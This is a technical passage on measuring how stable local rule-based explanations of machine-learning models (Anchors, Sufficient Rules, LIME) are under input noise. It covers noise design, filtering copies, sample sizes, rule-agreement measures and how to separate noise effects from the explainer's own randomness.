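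Standardised noise suits a comparison of explainers across datasets. A bank that wants to know whether an ordinary recording error could change an applicant's explanation needs noise that matches those errors, with a separate variance for each feature. If the bank has two independent readings of the same quantity, it can estimate the standard deviation of a single reading's error by dividing the standard deviation of their difference by √2. Income might get noise with a standard deviation of €30, while the loan amount gets none because the applicant chose it and the bank knows it exactly. This version requires more knowledge of the data, but its result is easy to interpret. Sengupta and colleagues also argue for disturbances that reflect realistic operating conditions.

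### Columns that cannot hold a fraction

Gaussian noise gives many ordinary columns meaningless values. *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification* (Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues, 2025) uses security alerts from a university network, and its table contains most of the difficult cases. One column holds a protocol number, where 6 means TCP and 17 means UDP, so a value of 11.4 has no useful meaning. Another holds port numbers, and several hold similarity scores from 0 to 1, with −1 meaning "not set". After the similarity columns are scaled to the range from 0 to 1, noise at ε = 0.1 would turn "not set" into an ordinary similarity score in about 6% of copies, and into a meaningless value in nearly all the others.

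The damage depends on the model. A decision tree that splits a yes/no column at 0.5 treats 0.8 as "yes", so the noise matters only when it moves the value across 0.5, which happens in 5.7% of copies at ε = 0.1. A neural network responds to 0.8 itself, a value that never appeared in its training data. Noise can also produce impossible combinations in one-hot columns, which encode a category as a single 1 among zeros. With three contract types in three columns, and any value above 0.5 counted as "yes", about 15% of copies at ε = 0.1 describe an applicant with no contract type or more than one.

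For whole numbers, rounding restores valid values but also removes most small noise. A count of previous loans, left in its own units, changes in 11% of copies at ε = 0.1 and almost never at ε = 0.01. For yes/no columns, flipping the value with a small probability q works better. *OpenXAI* sets

q = σ√(2/π)

The flip probability q equals the expected absolute size of a Gaussian change. Since a flip changes the value by exactly 1, the two kinds of column move equally far on average. With σ = 0.05, q is 4%, but with σ = 0.316 it is 25%, which is high for a column such as "has defaulted before". Matching the expected squared change instead gives q = ε, or 10% when σ = 0.316, and keeps the formula pε valid for the whole table.

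Agarwal and colleagues instead describe replacing each binary value with a new draw that equals 1 with probability 0.03. They chose a low probability so that few values would change. Taken literally, though, this procedure turns 97% of the ones into zeros. To change few values, they would need to flip each one with probability 0.03.

For a one-hot group, the tester should switch the whole category at once. Leaving all discrete columns unchanged is simpler and also defensible, as long as the tester reports that the test covers only the continuous features. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola caution that their continuous notion of stability may not suit models with discrete inputs.

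### Correlated features

Independent noise ignores the relationships between features. For example, income before and after tax might have a correlation of 0.95. If both features are standardised, their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.32. Independent noise at ε = 0.1 adds a disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.45 to that difference, so many copies combine gross and net incomes that look normal separately but that no real applicant has together.

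A changed rule is hard to interpret for such a copy, because the model may have had no training data near it. Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, raise this problem for tests that replace parts of a document, where the output may change because the altered input is unusual and not because information is missing. They compare candidate replacements by measuring how well the model still performs on altered test data. The same check works for noise, since a sharp fall in accuracy on the noisy copies probably means that they lie outside the region the model learned from. Amoukou and Brunel criticise Anchors for sampling features as if they were independent, but they add independent noise in their own stability test.

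The noise matches the data better if δ is drawn from N(0, εC) instead of N(0, εI), where C is the correlation matrix of the standardised features. In the tax example, the noise in the difference then has a standard deviation of 0.1, in proportion to the difference's natural spread. The expected squared length is still pε, because every diagonal entry of C is 1. Correlations can't capture firm limits, such as that nobody aged 24 has spent thirty years in a job, so the tester also has to discard copies that break them.

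Independent noise is still correct when the errors are independent. Two thermometers in the same room give strongly correlated readings, but each has its own error, so real data will contain slightly inconsistent pairs like those that independent noise produces.

### Keeping only copies with the same prediction

Most testers keep only the copies for which f(x̃) = f(x), because a changed prediction needs a new rule. Agarwal and colleagues require the same predicted class. An exact match is too strict for continuous outputs. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), which evaluates explanations of a model's uncertainty, draws 50 altered inputs and keeps those whose uncertainty estimate differs from the original's by less than 0.05. Such a tolerance is in the units of the output, so testers must choose it again for every model. The filter takes one model query per copy, far less computation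 than an explanation, so it should run before the explainer.

Near a decision boundary, the filter has the side effect of removing copies only from the far side. Suppose the boundary is a flat surface at distance d from the input, and the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction. The filter then removes a share Φ(−d/σ) of the copies, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

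| Distance of the input from the boundary | Copies discarded | Mean distance of the kept copies from the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1σ | 46% | 0.84σ |
| 0.5σ | 31% | 1.01σ |
| 1σ | 16% | 1.29σ |
| 2σ | 2% | 2.06σ |

If an input is 0.5σ from the model's decision boundary, the copies that survive the filter are on average twice as far from it. Anchors tends to give long rules to inputs near the boundary, so the copies may well get shorter rules than the original. Part of the difference between them would then come from the filter. The surviving copies may also agree with one another more than unfiltered copies would.

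The results should therefore include the share of discarded copies, ideally for each observation. *OpenXAI* draws 1,000 candidates and keeps 100 that have the original prediction, which gives every observation the same number of copies but doesn't show how many candidates got a different prediction. Few will, because its noise has a standard deviation of only 0.00001. But noise that small would move a standardised income by less than one cent, and for an explainer like Anchors the test would measure little more than re-run disagreement. Amoukou and Brunel don't report checking that their noise left the predictions unchanged, and such a check would be useful at a typical distance of 1.2.

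If the number of surviving copies varies between observations, the tester should average within each observation first and then across observations. Pooling all the copies gives the least weight to inputs near the boundary, where the rules may be least stable. It also helps to report the results separately for observations that lost, say, more than a fifth of their copies.

Even when a copy passes the filter, the model may make its prediction for a different reason, as in the benchmark that switches features when X5 crosses zero. Agarwal and colleagues similarly tested slightly altered inputs on a small neural network trained on two classes arranged in circles. The inputs all kept their predicted class, but the network's internal representations of some of them resembled those of the other class.

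### Real neighbours and worst cases

Gaussian noise is one way to obtain similar inputs. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of metrics for explanations, also lists uniform noise, values drawn from a feature's distribution in the data, and values taken from the nearest neighbour. The choice affects the outcome. SHAP is an explainer that gives each feature a numerical score, and *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* cites work by Pawlicki in which shuffling feature values disturbed these scores more than Gaussian noise did.

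Comparing an input with its nearest real neighbours, perhaps the closest five in the test set, avoids impossible values and preserves every relationship between features. But the tester can't choose how close the neighbours are. With 14 independent, normally distributed features, the nearest of 1,000 other records is typically about 2.7 away, more than twice the distance of a noisy copy at ε = 0.1. Correlations between features bring real records closer together, but people with unusual data will still have only distant neighbours, and a different rule for a distant neighbour isn't a sign of instability.

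Which point is "nearest" also depends on which features are used to measure distance. In Amoukou and Brunel's half-moon comparison, the two points had to be close only in their moon coordinates, so part of the difference between the points' rules may come from the other 100 features.

For explanations made of numerical scores, the worst-case measure of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola within a radius r is

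L(x) = max ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

where E(x) is the vector of scores. Most explainers can't supply the gradients that would guide such a search. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) therefore uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial input in light of the earlier results, and repeats the search with ten random seeds. It treats very small values of L as undesirable too, since they suggest an explanation that barely responds to the input.

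The ratio works poorly for rules. If a rule changes at a threshold, two inputs on either side of it can be arbitrarily close, so L can grow without limit. Dropping the denominator and searching for the largest difference between rules avoids this problem, but the result is still sensitive to randomness in the explainer. If an explainer returns a different rule in 10% of runs on an unchanged input, a search that calls it 50 times has a 99.5% chance of finding a "worst case" even when changing the input has no effect. An average over random copies also includes this variation, but the variation's expected contribution doesn't grow with the number of calls.

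A worst-case search makes sense when the explainer is deterministic and somebody might choose the input on purpose, such as an applicant or a lender looking for a convenient explanation. Random copies are more relevant for ordinary recording errors, but they will seldom include the rare inputs where the explanation changes a lot, and such inputs may exist even when the average result is good.

### How many observations and copies

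Suppose the tester draws n observations with m copies each and wants the average share of copies whose rule differs from the original's. The variance of that average is

Var = B/n + W/(nm)

B is the variance between observations, which is large when some observations have very stable rules and others do not. W is the average variance between copies of the same observation. Adding copies shrinks only the second term, while adding observations shrinks both.

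For example, suppose the rule changes in 30% of copies on average, and this share has a standard deviation of 0.3 across observations. Then B = 0.3² = 0.09 and W = 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.09 = 0.12.

| Observations | Copies of each | Explanations, with originals | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,100 | 0.032 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,100 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,100 | 0.030 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,500 | 0.014 |

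Going from 10 to 100 copies per observation takes nine times the work and barely reduces the error. Spreading roughly the same 5,000 explanations over 500 observations halves the error. Using more observations also helps when the explainer is random, because an odd rule for an original affects every comparison for that observation, however many copies there are.

Agarwal and colleagues use 100 observations with 50 copies each, and *OpenXAI* averages over 1,000 observations. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* runs each explainer 50 times on each of 50 inputs and correctly bases its confidence intervals on the 50 inputs. Treating the 2,500 runs as independent would make the intervals about seven times too narrow.

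To estimate an average, a reasonable plan is to draw 10 to 20 copies of each of several hundred randomly chosen observations. A pilot run gives estimates of B and W, which can be put into the formula to find the n needed for a given precision. In the example, ten copies of each of about 160 observations give a 95% interval of roughly ±0.05. More copies are worthwhile when a single case matters, such as one applicant's disputed refusal. With 50 copies, a share of 30% has a standard error of 0.065. Some measures also depend on m. For example, the number of different rules can only rise as copies are added, so m has to be the same in all runs being compared.

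To compare two explainers, the tester should give both the same observations and the same noisy copies, which removes much of the variation between inputs from the difference in their results. To compare noise scales, the tester can likewise draw one set of standard normal numbers and multiply it by each σ, so that each copy moves away from the original observation along a fixed line as σ grows.

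## Comparing the rules by size and by agreement

After running the explainer on every copy, the tester has one rule for the original observation and perhaps fifty for its copies. Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018), in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, distinguish two ways to compare them. Structural measures, such as rule size, describe each rule alone, and their values vary little when the method is stable. Comparative measures score pairs of rules by how much they have in common. A stability test needs both kinds, because rules can change a lot while their sizes stay the same.

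### Rule size

Most local rules are short but a few are very long, so their mean size is a poor summary. Amoukou and Brunel published the full counts for Nhanesi, a set of 8,593 records with 17 features from US health surveys. The counts cover test observations without noise.

| Rule size | Anchors | Share | Sufficient Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 704 | 71.0% | 775 | 77.7% |
| 2 | 127 | 12.8% | 145 | 14.5% |
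| 3 or 4 | 92 | 9.3% | 61 | 6.1% |
| 5 to 9 | 51 | 5.1% | 16 | 1.6% |
| 10 to 16 | 17 | 1.7% | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 991 | | 997 | |

The median rule size is 1 for both methods, but the mean is 1.82 for Anchors and 1.35 for Sufficient Rules. Nearly all of this difference comes from rules of five or more features, which make up about 7% of the Anchors rules and 1.6% of the Sufficient Rules. Without them, the means would be 1.36 and 1.28. A rule with 16 conditions hardly explains anything to the applicant who receives it, and the mean does not show that such long rules can occur.

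On another of the three datasets, the mean is actively misleading:

| Dataset (features) | Anchors: mean, variance, maximum | Sufficient Rules: mean, variance, maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Compas (14) | 1.83, 1.89, 11 | 1.6, 0.96, 7 |
| Nhanesi (17) | 1.8, 3.91, 16 | 1.3, 0.65, 7 |
| Attrition (27) | 0.82, 4.24, 21 | 1.15, 0.90, 9 |

(Amoukou and Brunel's table labels the middle figure "std", but their text calls it a variance. The Nhanesi counts show that the text is right, since their standard deviation is only 1.98.)

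On Attrition, a dataset about employees leaving their jobs, Anchors has the lower mean rule length, 0.82, but also the longest rule in the table, with 21 of the 27 features. A mean below 1 is possible only if some rules are empty, and given the variance and the maximum, more than a third must be. The mean is therefore a poor summary, because it averages empty rules with very long ones. The model probably predicts "stays" for nearly everyone, which makes the empty rule precise enough for those employees, while some of the others need very long rules.

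The tester should tabulate rule sizes for the originals and, separately, for the copies at each noise scale. Longer rules at larger ε may mean that the noise is moving copies closer to a decision boundary. The tables can match even when individual rules change, such as when one observation's rule grows from one feature to three and another's shrinks from three to one. To detect such changes, the tester can calculate the average absolute difference in size between each copy's rule and its original's rule.

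### Empty rules

An empty rule is a valid result, which Anchors returns when the model gives the same prediction for at least 95% of the sampled inputs and no condition is needed. The table of sizes should therefore include a row for size 0. The published Nhanesi counts have no such row, and they add up to 991 for one method and 997 for the other. If Amoukou and Brunel explained 1,000 observations with each method, the missing nine and three may have been empty rules, but readers can't confirm this from the counts.

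Runs in which the explainer crashed, timed out or found no valid rule belong in a separate row, because recording them as size 0 would count failures as very short explanations.

Formulas that divide by the number of features used also fail when both rules are empty, because they give 0/0. *Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025), a study of explanations for text, sets the similarity to zero whenever two explanations share nothing. This works for lists of words, but it would score two empty rules as completely different when they are identical. For rules, it is better to score two empty rules as 1 and an empty rule against any non-empty rule as 0.

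With that convention, empty rules can make an explainer look very stable. If 40% of observations always get the empty rule and the others have an average agreement of 0.5, the overall average is 0.7. The tester should also report the average without the empty pairs.

### Why equal size does not mean agreement

The bank's Rule A (income and age) and Rule B (loan amount and time in job) both have size 2 but no features in common. Comparing only their sizes would have shown no change after the clerk's correction.

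Guidotti and Ruggieri found the same problem with whole models. They trained decision trees, rule sets and linear models on 50 overlapping samples of each of ten datasets, then compared the features that the models used. On census data, the number of features varied little. They call this "a distorted indication of stability" because two models can use the same number of features but not the same ones. When they rebalanced the classes before training, the number of features varied less from model to model, but for the trees and rule sets, the agreement between pairs of models became more variable. Anyone looking only at size would have concluded that rebalancing had helped. The study compared models retrained on new samples rather than local rules for noisy copies, but the same argument about counting features applies.

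### Measures of agreement

Let C and C′ be the sets of conditions in two rules, and F and F′ the sets of features that the rules restrict.

The strictest measure is 1 if C = C′ and 0 otherwise. Its average is the share of pairs with identical rules, which is easy to explain. It suits Anchors, whose conditions can begin and end only at fixed bin edges. It is often too strict for Sufficient Rules, because an endpoint can move slightly with little practical effect. The tester should put the rules into a standard form before comparing them, so that "age at most 25" and "age below 26" count as the same condition when ages are whole numbers.

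Counting shared conditions gives partial credit:

condition agreement = |C ∩ C′| / |C ∪ C′|

A condition still counts only if it matches exactly, so on this measure "income at most €1,500" differs as much from "income at most €1,510" as it does from a condition on age.

The next step is to ignore the endpoints and compare only the features. The two usual formulas are

Jaccard: J = |F ∩ F′| / |F ∪ F′|

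Dice: D = 2|F ∩ F′| / (|F| + |F′|) = 2J / (1 + J)

For a single pair of rules, Dice is never lower than Jaccard, and the two always rank pairs in the same order. But their averages can rank explainers differently. An explainer with half its pairs scoring 0 and half scoring 1 averages 0.5 on both measures. An explainer whose pairs all have a Jaccard similarity of 0.5 also averages 0.5 on Jaccard, but 0.67 on Dice. A Dice average from one test is therefore not comparable with a Jaccard average from another.

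Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, used the Jaccard similarity of features to compare Anchors with their own explainer, LORE. LORE generates artificial neighbours of the input, fits a small decision tree to them and reads the rule off the tree. They ran each explainer ten times on the same input, and LORE's rules agreed with each other more than Anchors' rules did on every dataset and model. For a support vector machine, the average similarity was 0.82 for LORE and 0.32 for Anchors on German credit data, but 0.71 and 0.70 on Compas. The comparison probably favours LORE somewhat, because the measure ignores differences in endpoints, which affect LORE more. LORE grows a new tree in every run, so its endpoints can move freely, whereas those of Anchors can only jump between bins.

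Comparing features also misses cases where the conditions on those features change completely. If the clerk corrects the income to €1,510, the explainer might return "income above €1,500 and at most €2,100, and age at most 25". This rule uses the same features as Rule A, so J = 1, but no applicant can satisfy both rules.

### Overlap of the boxes

A rule picks out a box of feature values, and the tester can measure how far two boxes overlap by counting data points:

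overlap = (rows that satisfy both rules) / (rows that satisfy at least one)

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026) compare explanations this way in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*. They use regions with curved boundaries and add noise to the data the explainer learns from instead of to the input being explained, but the formula works for any region.

At the bank, Rule A covers 200 of the 1,000 past applications and Rule B covers 120. If 60 applications satisfy both, the overlap is 60/260, or 0.23, even though the rules share no features. Young applicants on low incomes tend to have started their jobs recently, so the two rules cover some of the same people.

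This measure weights each condition by how much it restricts the rule. If Rule A gains a third condition, its Jaccard similarity to the original is 2/3, whatever the condition is. The overlap is 0.95 if 190 of the 200 applicants satisfy the new condition, which makes the change trivial, but 0.25 if only 50 do.

Comparing boxes also works better when features are correlated. If one rule restricts income before tax and another restricts income after tax, their feature agreement is zero, but their boxes may contain nearly the same records. Guidotti and Ruggieri point to a related finding from research on feature selection, that unstable choices of features don't necessarily make a classifier's predictions unstable, because some features are redundant. The two rules may still look different to the applicant who has to read them, so measuring overlap can't replace comparing features.

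Empty rules need no special convention here. Every row satisfies an empty rule, so two empty rules overlap completely, and the overlap between an empty rule and any other rule equals the other rule's coverage.

The main weakness is that long rules may cover very few rows. A rule with 0.5% coverage covers about five rows in a sample of 1,000, and an overlap based on five rows is mostly due to chance. The tester needs a large sample and should use the same one for every pair. The result also depends on that sample, as coverage does.

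### Whether each rule covers the other input

The most lenient check is whether the copy satisfies the original's rule and the original satisfies the copy's rule. Rules A and B pass, since the applicant satisfies both at €1,480 and at €1,482. The check therefore can't detect a switch between two equally valid reasons. An empty rule always passes, and so does any rule broad enough to cover the whole neighbourhood.

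The two directions can give different results, so the tester should record them separately. In the L-shaped region described earlier, the corner point satisfies its neighbour's rule, but the neighbour doesn't satisfy the corner point's.

This check is most useful for separating unavoidable changes in the rule from avoidable ones. A copy that no longer satisfies the original's rule cannot receive that rule again, however stable the explainer is. Suppose 12 of 50 copies fall outside the original's rule, and 30 of the other 38 receive the same rule as the original. The share of identical rules is then 60% among all 50 copies but 79% among the 38 that could have received the same rule. Finding the 12 copies takes almost no computation, since it requires only the original's rule and the copies' feature values.

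### The measures applied to a published pair

The two Anchors rules from Amoukou and Brunel's half-moon experiment provide a real example for comparing the measures. Of the 102 features in those data, only X1, X2 and Z1 affect the label.

| Feature | Rule for the first point | Rule for the second point |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | above −0.03 | above 1.04 |
| X2 | | at most −0.20 |
| Z1 | above 0.01 | above 0.01 |
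| Z9 | above −1.66 | |
| Z28 | | above 0.01 |
| Z32 | at most −1.57 | |
| Z44 | above 1.66 | |
| Z45 | | at most −1.57 |

The rules have the same size and share two of eight features. They share only one of nine distinct conditions, the one on Z1.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Rule size | 5 and 5 |
| Identical rules | 0 |
| Condition agreement | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| Jaccard similarity of features | 2/8 = 0.25 |
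| Dice similarity of features | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Share of all 102 features that both rules use or both leave out | 96/102 = 0.94 |
| Overlap of the boxes | roughly 0.01 |

The 0.94 is one minus the Hamming distance, which is the form of the measure that Chen and colleagues use. This distance is the share of features that only one of the two explanations uses (here 6/102, or 0.06), so the score counts every feature that both rules leave out as agreement. With 102 features and five conditions per rule, both rules leave out at least 92 features, and the score could not have fallen below 0.90 even if the rules had shared nothing. The Hamming distance makes every explainer look stable when the rules are short and the data has many features.

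The added features have a normal distribution with a variance of 5.8, and each threshold lies close to a quartile or the median of its feature. If the added features were independent, the first rule would cover an estimated just under 2% of the data, the second a little under 1%, and about 0.04% would satisfy both. The boxes overlap far less than their shared features suggest, because both rules have several conditions that each exclude half or three quarters of the data.

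The last check, whether each point satisfies the other's rule, needs the points' values on the Z features, which Amoukou and Brunel don't give.

The two points had to be close only in X1 and X2, so their rules are weak evidence of sensitivity to small changes. If the second point was otherwise an ordinary observation, it would typically be about 34 away from the first across the added features, whereas a noisy copy at ε = 0.1 moves only about 3. The second point would then have roughly a 5% chance of satisfying the first rule's conditions on Z9, Z32 and Z44. If it failed any of them, no explainer could have returned the first rule for it.

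The irrelevant features in these two rules were typical of the experiment. Over 1,000 observations, the Anchors rules had ten features on average, and 48% of the features Anchors selected were irrelevant. The Sufficient Rules had two features on average, and 3% of those selected were irrelevant. Including irrelevant features is a fault even when an explainer is perfectly stable.

The Sufficient Rules method gave both points the same two rules, one on X1 and Z1 and the other on X2 and Z1. If a program picks one of the two at random and prints only that, half of all pairs of points will disagree, with a Jaccard similarity of 1/3, even though the method found the same two rules every time. To avoid this, the tester should compare the full sets of rules or make the program break ties in a fixed way.

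### Agreement by chance

Two rules can share features simply because they are long or because the data have few features to choose from. If each rule were a random selection from all the features, the average Jaccard similarity would be as follows:

| Features in each rule | 14 features in the data | 102 features in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
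| 11 | 0.65 | 0.06 |

The score of 0.25 for the half-moon rules is well above chance for 102 features, but it is about what random selection would give on a dataset with 14 features, such as Compas. Two 11-feature rules on Compas must share at least eight features, so their Jaccard similarity is at least 0.57. An explainer that returns long rules can therefore score better on this measure than one with short, mostly consistent rules.

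Guidotti and Ruggieri also use a measure that partly corrects for this. They write each set of features as a row of ones and zeros and calculate Pearson's correlation between the two rows. Features chosen at random give a correlation of about zero, whatever the size of the rules. For the half-moon pair, the correlation is 0.37. The correlation is undefined when either rule uses no features or all of them.

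Real explainers don't choose features at random, however. If income dominates the bank's model, most rules will contain it, and two unrelated applicants will have similar rules. A more realistic baseline is the average agreement between rules for different observations, which the tester can calculate from the rules already collected. Let s be the average agreement between copies of the same observation and s₀ the average between different observations. Then

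adjusted agreement = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

With s = 0.8 and s₀ = 0.6, the adjusted agreement is 0.5. Adjusted agreement measures how much of the agreement is specific to the observation. The unadjusted figure is still valid. If one reason accounts for nearly all refusals, the rules should agree across applicants, and a low adjusted agreement would not be a fault.

### Counting the distinct rules

The simplest summary of many runs is the distinct-rule count, the number of different rules that the explainer returned. Amoukou and Brunel report their main stability results in this form. The count needs no formula for similarity, but it ignores how often each rule appears. In the following example, two explainers each return ten different rules over 50 runs:

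| How often each rule appears | Distinct-rule count | Chance that two runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| One rule 41 times, nine others once each | 10 | 67% |
| Ten rules 5 times each | 10 | 8% |

A user of the first explainer will usually see the same rule again, while a user of the second almost never will. The last column comes from the formula

chance that two runs agree = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (m(m − 1))

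where nᵢ is the number of times rule i appears and m is the number of runs. For the first explainer this is 41 × 40 / (50 × 49), since the rules that appear once add nothing.

The count also depends heavily on the number of runs. If the first explainer returns its main rule 82% of the time and a new rule otherwise, its expected count rises from 10 in 50 runs to 91 in 500. If the second explainer has only ten rules, its count stays at 10, so the more stable explainer would look nine times worse in the longer test. The chance that two runs agree stays at about 67% for the first explainer and 10% for the second.

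A third problem is that the count gives every difference between rules the same weight. Ten rules that differ only by a few euros in their income limit count the same as ten rules with no features in common. This matters more for methods whose rules can have many different endpoints.

Comparing each copy only with the original makes the result depend on a single rule. If the original observation happened to receive one of the nine rare rules in the first row of the table, only one copy in 50 would agree with it, although the copies agree with one another 67% of the time. Comparing all pairs of copies, as Guidotti and Ruggieri do for their models, avoids this problem. With 50 copies there are 1,225 pairs, but the explainer doesn't have to run again. The comparison with the original is still worth reporting, because the original's rule is the one the applicant received.

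### How much the choice of measure matters

The half-moon pair scored anywhere from 0 to 0.94, depending on the measure. Such differences can change the outcome of a whole test, as in research on explanations for text. Burger, Walter and Le (2024), in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, studied LIME, which lists the words behind a prediction and their weights. They replaced words in a text with close substitutes until the similarity between the old and new lists fell below a threshold, while keeping the predicted class the same. They tested batches of 50 examples with nine measures and four thresholds.

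On short tweets with a threshold of 50%, the search found instability in 88% of cases with the ordinary Jaccard similarity, 0% with a Jaccard similarity that gave more weight to important words, and 100% with a measure based on Kendall's tau. The last measure penalises every position at which the two lists differ. Burger and colleagues attribute the 100% mainly to LIME's own randomness, which was enough to reorder the lists.

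These percentages somewhat overstate the effect of the measure, because each measure also guided the search for substitutes, so the altered texts differed from one measure to another. But in one example, eight measures scored the same two lists, and the scores still ranged from 0.10 to 0.90.

The choice of threshold affected the results as much as the choice of similarity measure. For texts describing medical symptoms, the share of cases classed as unstable using ordinary Jaccard similarity rose from 6% at a threshold of 30% to 52% at 40% and 98% at 50%. Nothing in the data indicates which threshold is right, so it is safer to report the average similarity and its distribution than the share of pairs below a threshold.

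Burger later rescored the same altered texts with measures that gave partial credit when a word had been replaced by a similar one. For the symptom texts and a threshold of 50%, the share of successful attacks fell from 98% to 8% with the Jaccard similarity and from 92% to 0% with Spearman's footrule, which adds up the changes in each word's position. Some fall was inevitable, because the altered texts came from a search for low scores on the original measures, and the new measures could only raise those scores. Averaged over the four thresholds, the Jaccard success rate fell from 64% to 8% when Burger measured word similarity with numerical word representations, but only to 28% with a thesaurus.

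Rules on tabular data have no word order, so measures based on rank don't apply, but the tester can still give partial credit. For a feature that appears in both rules, the tester can replace the all-or-nothing match with the overlap of the two intervals, measured on the data. In the half-moon pair, about 75% of observations have X1 above −0.03 and about 25% have X1 above 1.04, so the credit is about 1/3 for X1. It is 1 for Z1. Dividing the total by the eight features gives 0.17, between the 0.11 for exact conditions and the 0.25 for features alone. All three figures are defensible, so the tester should choose the measure before seeing the results.

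### A minimum set of measures

No single number covers everything a reader needs to know. Chen and colleagues do combine three overlaps, for the input region, the selected features and the output region, into an average that they call retention. In a test on synthetic data, retention was 0.586 after what they describe as aggressive retraining of the model and 0.573 after medium retraining. The average alone doesn't reveal which of the three parts changed in each case. For local rules, a short table with separate entries is more informative. At each noise scale, including ε = 0, it should contain:

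1. The distribution of rule sizes for the originals and for the copies, with separate rows for empty rules and for failed explanations.
2. The share of pairs of copies with identical rules, and the share of copies whose rule is identical to the original's.
3. The average Jaccard similarity of the features, next to the same average for rules from different observations.
4. The average overlap of the boxes on one fixed sample of data.
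5. The share of copies that still satisfy the original's rule, with the comparisons to the original repeated for those copies alone.

The test report should also state the number of features in the data, the number of copies and how empty rules were treated. All the entries come from explanations the tester has already generated. If there is room for only one measure of agreement, the share of identical rules is a good choice for Anchors, because its bin edges are fixed. For Sufficient Rules, the overlap of the boxes is better, because it changes little when the endpoints move slightly but still shows when the rule applies to different people.

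## Separating the effect of noise from the explainer's own randomness

The test needs a run at ε = 0 because a sampling explainer's results can differ even when the input stays the same, as Amoukou and Brunel found for Anchors. In *S-LIME* (2021), 100 runs of LIME on one record from a breast cancer dataset did not agree on the five most important features. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) tested LIME on unchanged texts before altering any. Changing the number of samples from the default of 5,000 cut the similarity between explanations by 16% to 28.5% on average, and by more for longer documents.

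Without such a baseline, results are hard to interpret. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola added Gaussian noise to an image of a handwritten digit and explained the model's predictions for three noisy versions. The model's class probability barely changed, but the explanations from LIME and from occlusion, a method that covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, varied greatly. Occlusion involves no randomness, so the noise must have caused its changes. LIME samples randomly, and because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report no repeated runs on the original digit, we can't tell how much of its variation came from the noise.

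### Re-run disagreement and the excess

Run the explainer m times on an observation, with a new random seed each time, and call the resulting rules R₁ to Rₘ. (A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same draws.) Then run it once on each of m noisy copies, again with new seeds, and call those rules R̃₁ to R̃ₘ. Let a(R, R′) be any measure of agreement between 0 and 1, such as 1 for identical rules and 0 for all others. Re-run disagreement is

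D(0) = 1 − average of a(Rᵢ, Rⱼ) over all pairs with i ≠ j

The disagreement at noise scale ε is

D(ε) = 1 − average of a(Rᵢ, R̃ⱼ) over all i and j

and the part that the noise adds is the excess, D(ε) − D(0).

For example, suppose the bank's explainer returns these rules for one applicant:

| | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 runs on the unchanged record | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 50 noisy copies | 20 | 8 | 22 |

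Counting only identical rules as agreement,

D(0) = 1 − (40 × 39 + 10 × 9) / (50 × 49) = 0.33

D(ε) = 1 − (40 × 20 + 10 × 8) / (50 × 50) = 0.65

The excess is 0.32, so about half of the disagreement would have occurred without any noise. A single run on the original would have given a disagreement of 0.60 if it returned Rule A and 0.84 if it returned Rule B.

The excess understates how many copies the noise affected. Suppose a share c of the copies get rules that the original never gets, while the rest behave like re-runs. Then

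D(ε) = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − D(0)), so c = excess / (1 − D(0))

In the example, c is 0.32/0.67, or 0.48, close to the fraction of copies that got Rule C (22 of 50, or 0.44). The same formula shows why sensitivity to noise can be hard to see when an explainer is very random. If D(0) = 0.9, the excess can't be above 0.1, even if every copy gets a rule that the original never gets.

The excess can also be negative, and not only by chance. Suppose re-runs split 60 to 40 between two rules because the search was nearly tied, and the noise moves every copy to where the search always returns the more common rule. Then D(0) is 0.48 but D(ε) is 0.40.

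A tester who counts distinct rules instead must make the same number of runs at every scale, because the count rises with the number of runs. Averages over pairs don't have this bias, but equal numbers of runs still make the results easier to compare.

If only D(0) is needed, two runs per observation are enough. *LEMON* (2021), which explains models that decide whether two database records describe the same thing, used two seeds for each sampled example and averaged the similarities. The aim was to be confident that when the model changed, differences between explanations came from that change and not from the explainer's instability. The same reasoning applies when the input changes.

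### How often noise crosses a threshold

Before running anything, the tester can predict how the noise scale should matter. If a value lies at distance d from the nearest bin edge, noise with standard deviation σ carries it across with probability

Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. (If the value has an edge close by on each side, the two probabilities add up.) The middle columns of the table apply this to standardised values 0.2 away from their edges. The last two columns give the average over all observations for a normally distributed feature with edges at its quartiles, and for five independent features of this kind.

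| ε | One value 0.2 from its edge | At least one of five such values | One feature, average observation | At least one of five features, average observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26% | 78% | 25% | 77% |
| 0.01 | 2.3% | 11% | 8.2% | 35% |
| 0.001 | nearly 0 | nearly 0 | 2.6% | 12% |

For a single observation, crossings become very rare once σ is well below d. The average crossing rate over a dataset falls much more slowly, roughly in proportion to σ, because some observations always lie very close to an edge. A disagreement of several percent at ε = 0.001 is therefore no reason to suspect a bug.

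Some values lie exactly on an edge. If more than half of the bank's applicants have no previous loans, the median of that column is 0, and Anchors can use the condition "previous loans at most 0". An applicant with no previous loans then has d = 0, so the formula gives 50% at any noise scale. Even at ε = 0.000001, half of the applicant's copies fail the condition unless the tester rounds the column or leaves it unchanged.

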